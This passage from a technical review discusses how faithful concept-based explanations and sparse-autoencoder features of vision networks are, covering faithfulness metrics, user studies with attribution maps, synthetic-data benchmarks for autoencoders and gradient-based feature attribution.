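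Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that such tests are unreliable for the same reasons as pixel deletion. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly, and the rebuilt activations may be unlike any that the network normally produces. They propose a test that leaves the activations alone. It predicts the score of every class $i$ directly from the explanation:

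$$\hat{S}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, u_{i,k}$$

Here $u_{i,k}$ is the amount of concept $k$ in the picture and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance for class $i$. The closer these predictions are to the network's real scores, the more faithful the explanation. If the real score is $5u_1 + 2u_2$, importances of 5 and 2 reproduce it exactly.

Kumar and Ahuja tried their test and two older ones on deliberately spoiled explanations. One older test gave random importances a perfect score because it never used the importances. The other trained a small network to turn concepts back into activations. One version of it matched the model's top choice 97.6% of the time for a completely random explanation and 9.0% of the time for a perfect one. The new test penalised both kinds of spoiled explanation. Using it, they found that many visually convincing concept methods are unfaithful.

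Kumar and Ahuja's criticism of the older tests is persuasive, but their own test makes the strong demand that importances work as weights a reader can multiply and add. Sobol indices were never meant to be used this way, because they are shares of variance and have no sign. A method could therefore do badly on this test and still rank the concepts correctly. Kumar and Ahuja would reply that users need to be able to get from the explanation to the answer, and a ranking alone doesn't let them.

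### Using maps and concepts together

CRAFT's results suggest that adding maps to concept explanations can help people predict a network's answers. On the huskies, people predicted 84.8% of the answers with concepts alone and 94.5% when they also had concept maps. The maps made little difference on the leaves or the foxes. This pattern fits the earlier finding that location is most useful when a network relies on the background.

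Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested concept explanations combined with attribution maps in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve dermatology specialists and trainees each diagnosed ten skin conditions with the help of a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts, such as "plaque" or "scale", and then works out its answer from those predictions alone. All participants saw the concepts and could change their values to see how the answer changed, and half also saw attribution maps.

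The group with maps got 81.7% of its 60 diagnoses right, and the group without maps got 75.0% of its 60 right. The model alone was right on 70% of the pictures. The maps' advantage is encouraging, but it comes to four diagnoses and was not statistically significant (one-tailed $p = 0.09$), so it could easily be chance.

Furby and colleagues also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play Blackjack with advice from a similar model. Seeing the concepts improved their play. With an accurate model, for example, they chose the best move 91.0% of the time when they saw the concepts and 84.6% when they didn't. Maps gave no clear benefit. Among people who could edit the concepts, those who saw maps did slightly worse with the accurate model and somewhat better with a less accurate one.

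The researchers warn of over-trust among these players and link it to editing concepts, not to the maps, but the evidence for it is weak. When people edited a concept, they agreed with the model on 86.7% of moves, compared with 77.1% otherwise, but their play did not improve significantly. The 86.7% counts agreement with any answer the model gave before or after the edit, so editing gave people more answers to agree with. They agreed with the model's original answer 76.7% of the time, about as often as everyone else.

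### Do sparse autoencoders do better?

Sparse autoencoders can learn thousands of features without labels, so they avoid some of the problems with chosen concepts. In user studies, participants have mostly judged whether the features make sense. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students each spent about two hours rating features as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026), 32 people judged whether one feature represented a valid part of another, such as a part of an object. They accepted more of the links the method had learned than of links based on how often features occur together.

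These tasks resemble CRAFT's intruder test. They show that people can recognise a feature, but not that knowing it helps them predict the network's output. A feature can look sensible even if the autoencoder has missed most of what the network represents.

Artificial data allows a stricter check because researchers know the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers built from a few of 3,200 known features. Three types of autoencoder reproduced 67% to 73% of the variation in these activations but recovered almost none of the true features. A fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one setting. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, although real networks may be easier or harder than this case.

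*SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides a larger test of this kind. It pairs the learned directions $w_j$ with the true directions $d_i$ to get the best overall match, and averages their similarity:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)} \left| w_j^\top d_i \right|$$

where $L$ and $N$ are the numbers of learned and true features. A value of 1 means a perfect match. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same artificial model, with 16,384 known features, to check whether popular benchmark scores track the true quality of an autoencoder.

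Known answers are harder to obtain for photographs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) identifies this as a gap in research on vision models. Even with labelled concepts, a mismatch might mean only that the network uses different concepts from the people who wrote the labels. In their survey, Barez and colleagues also list failures in the method itself, including duplicate features and features that change when training starts from a different random state.

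### Gradients inside the network

Once an autoencoder has found thousands of features, someone has to work out which ones affected a particular answer. Switching off each feature in turn and rerunning the network gives a direct measurement, but an autoencoder with 8,192 features would need up to 8,192 runs. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them in one backward pass:

$$S(z) - S(z \text{ with } z_j = 0) \approx z_j \frac{\partial S}{\partial z_j}$$

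Here $z_j$ is the amount of feature $j$. This is gradient times input, applied to features instead of pixels. Researchers who study network internals use the same shortcut and call it attribution patching.

The estimate is exact if the score changes in a straight line as the feature goes from zero to its current amount. Otherwise it can be too low or too high. Saturation makes it too low, as it does for pixels. It is too high if, for example, the score is $\text{ReLU}(z - 1)$, where $z$ is the amount of the feature, and $z = 2$. The gradient is then 1 and the estimate is 2, but switching off the feature lowers the score by only 1.

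Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the correct answer of 1 here and handles saturation. When many features change together along the path, it divides the total change in the output among them, so a feature's share can differ from the effect of switching off that feature alone. It still needs far fewer runs than testing thousands of features separately.

These estimates are exact for concepts in the layer just before the class scores, but not necessarily in earlier layers, where gradients may also be noisier. In the deletion test by Fel and colleagues, TCAV ranked concepts less well than Sobol indices did, which is consistent with this. But TCAV ignores the size of the derivative, so the test probably understates how well gradient times input would do.

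A sensible compromise is to use gradients to shortlist features and then switch off each one separately. This corrects overestimates, but it can't recover a saturated feature missing from the shortlist.
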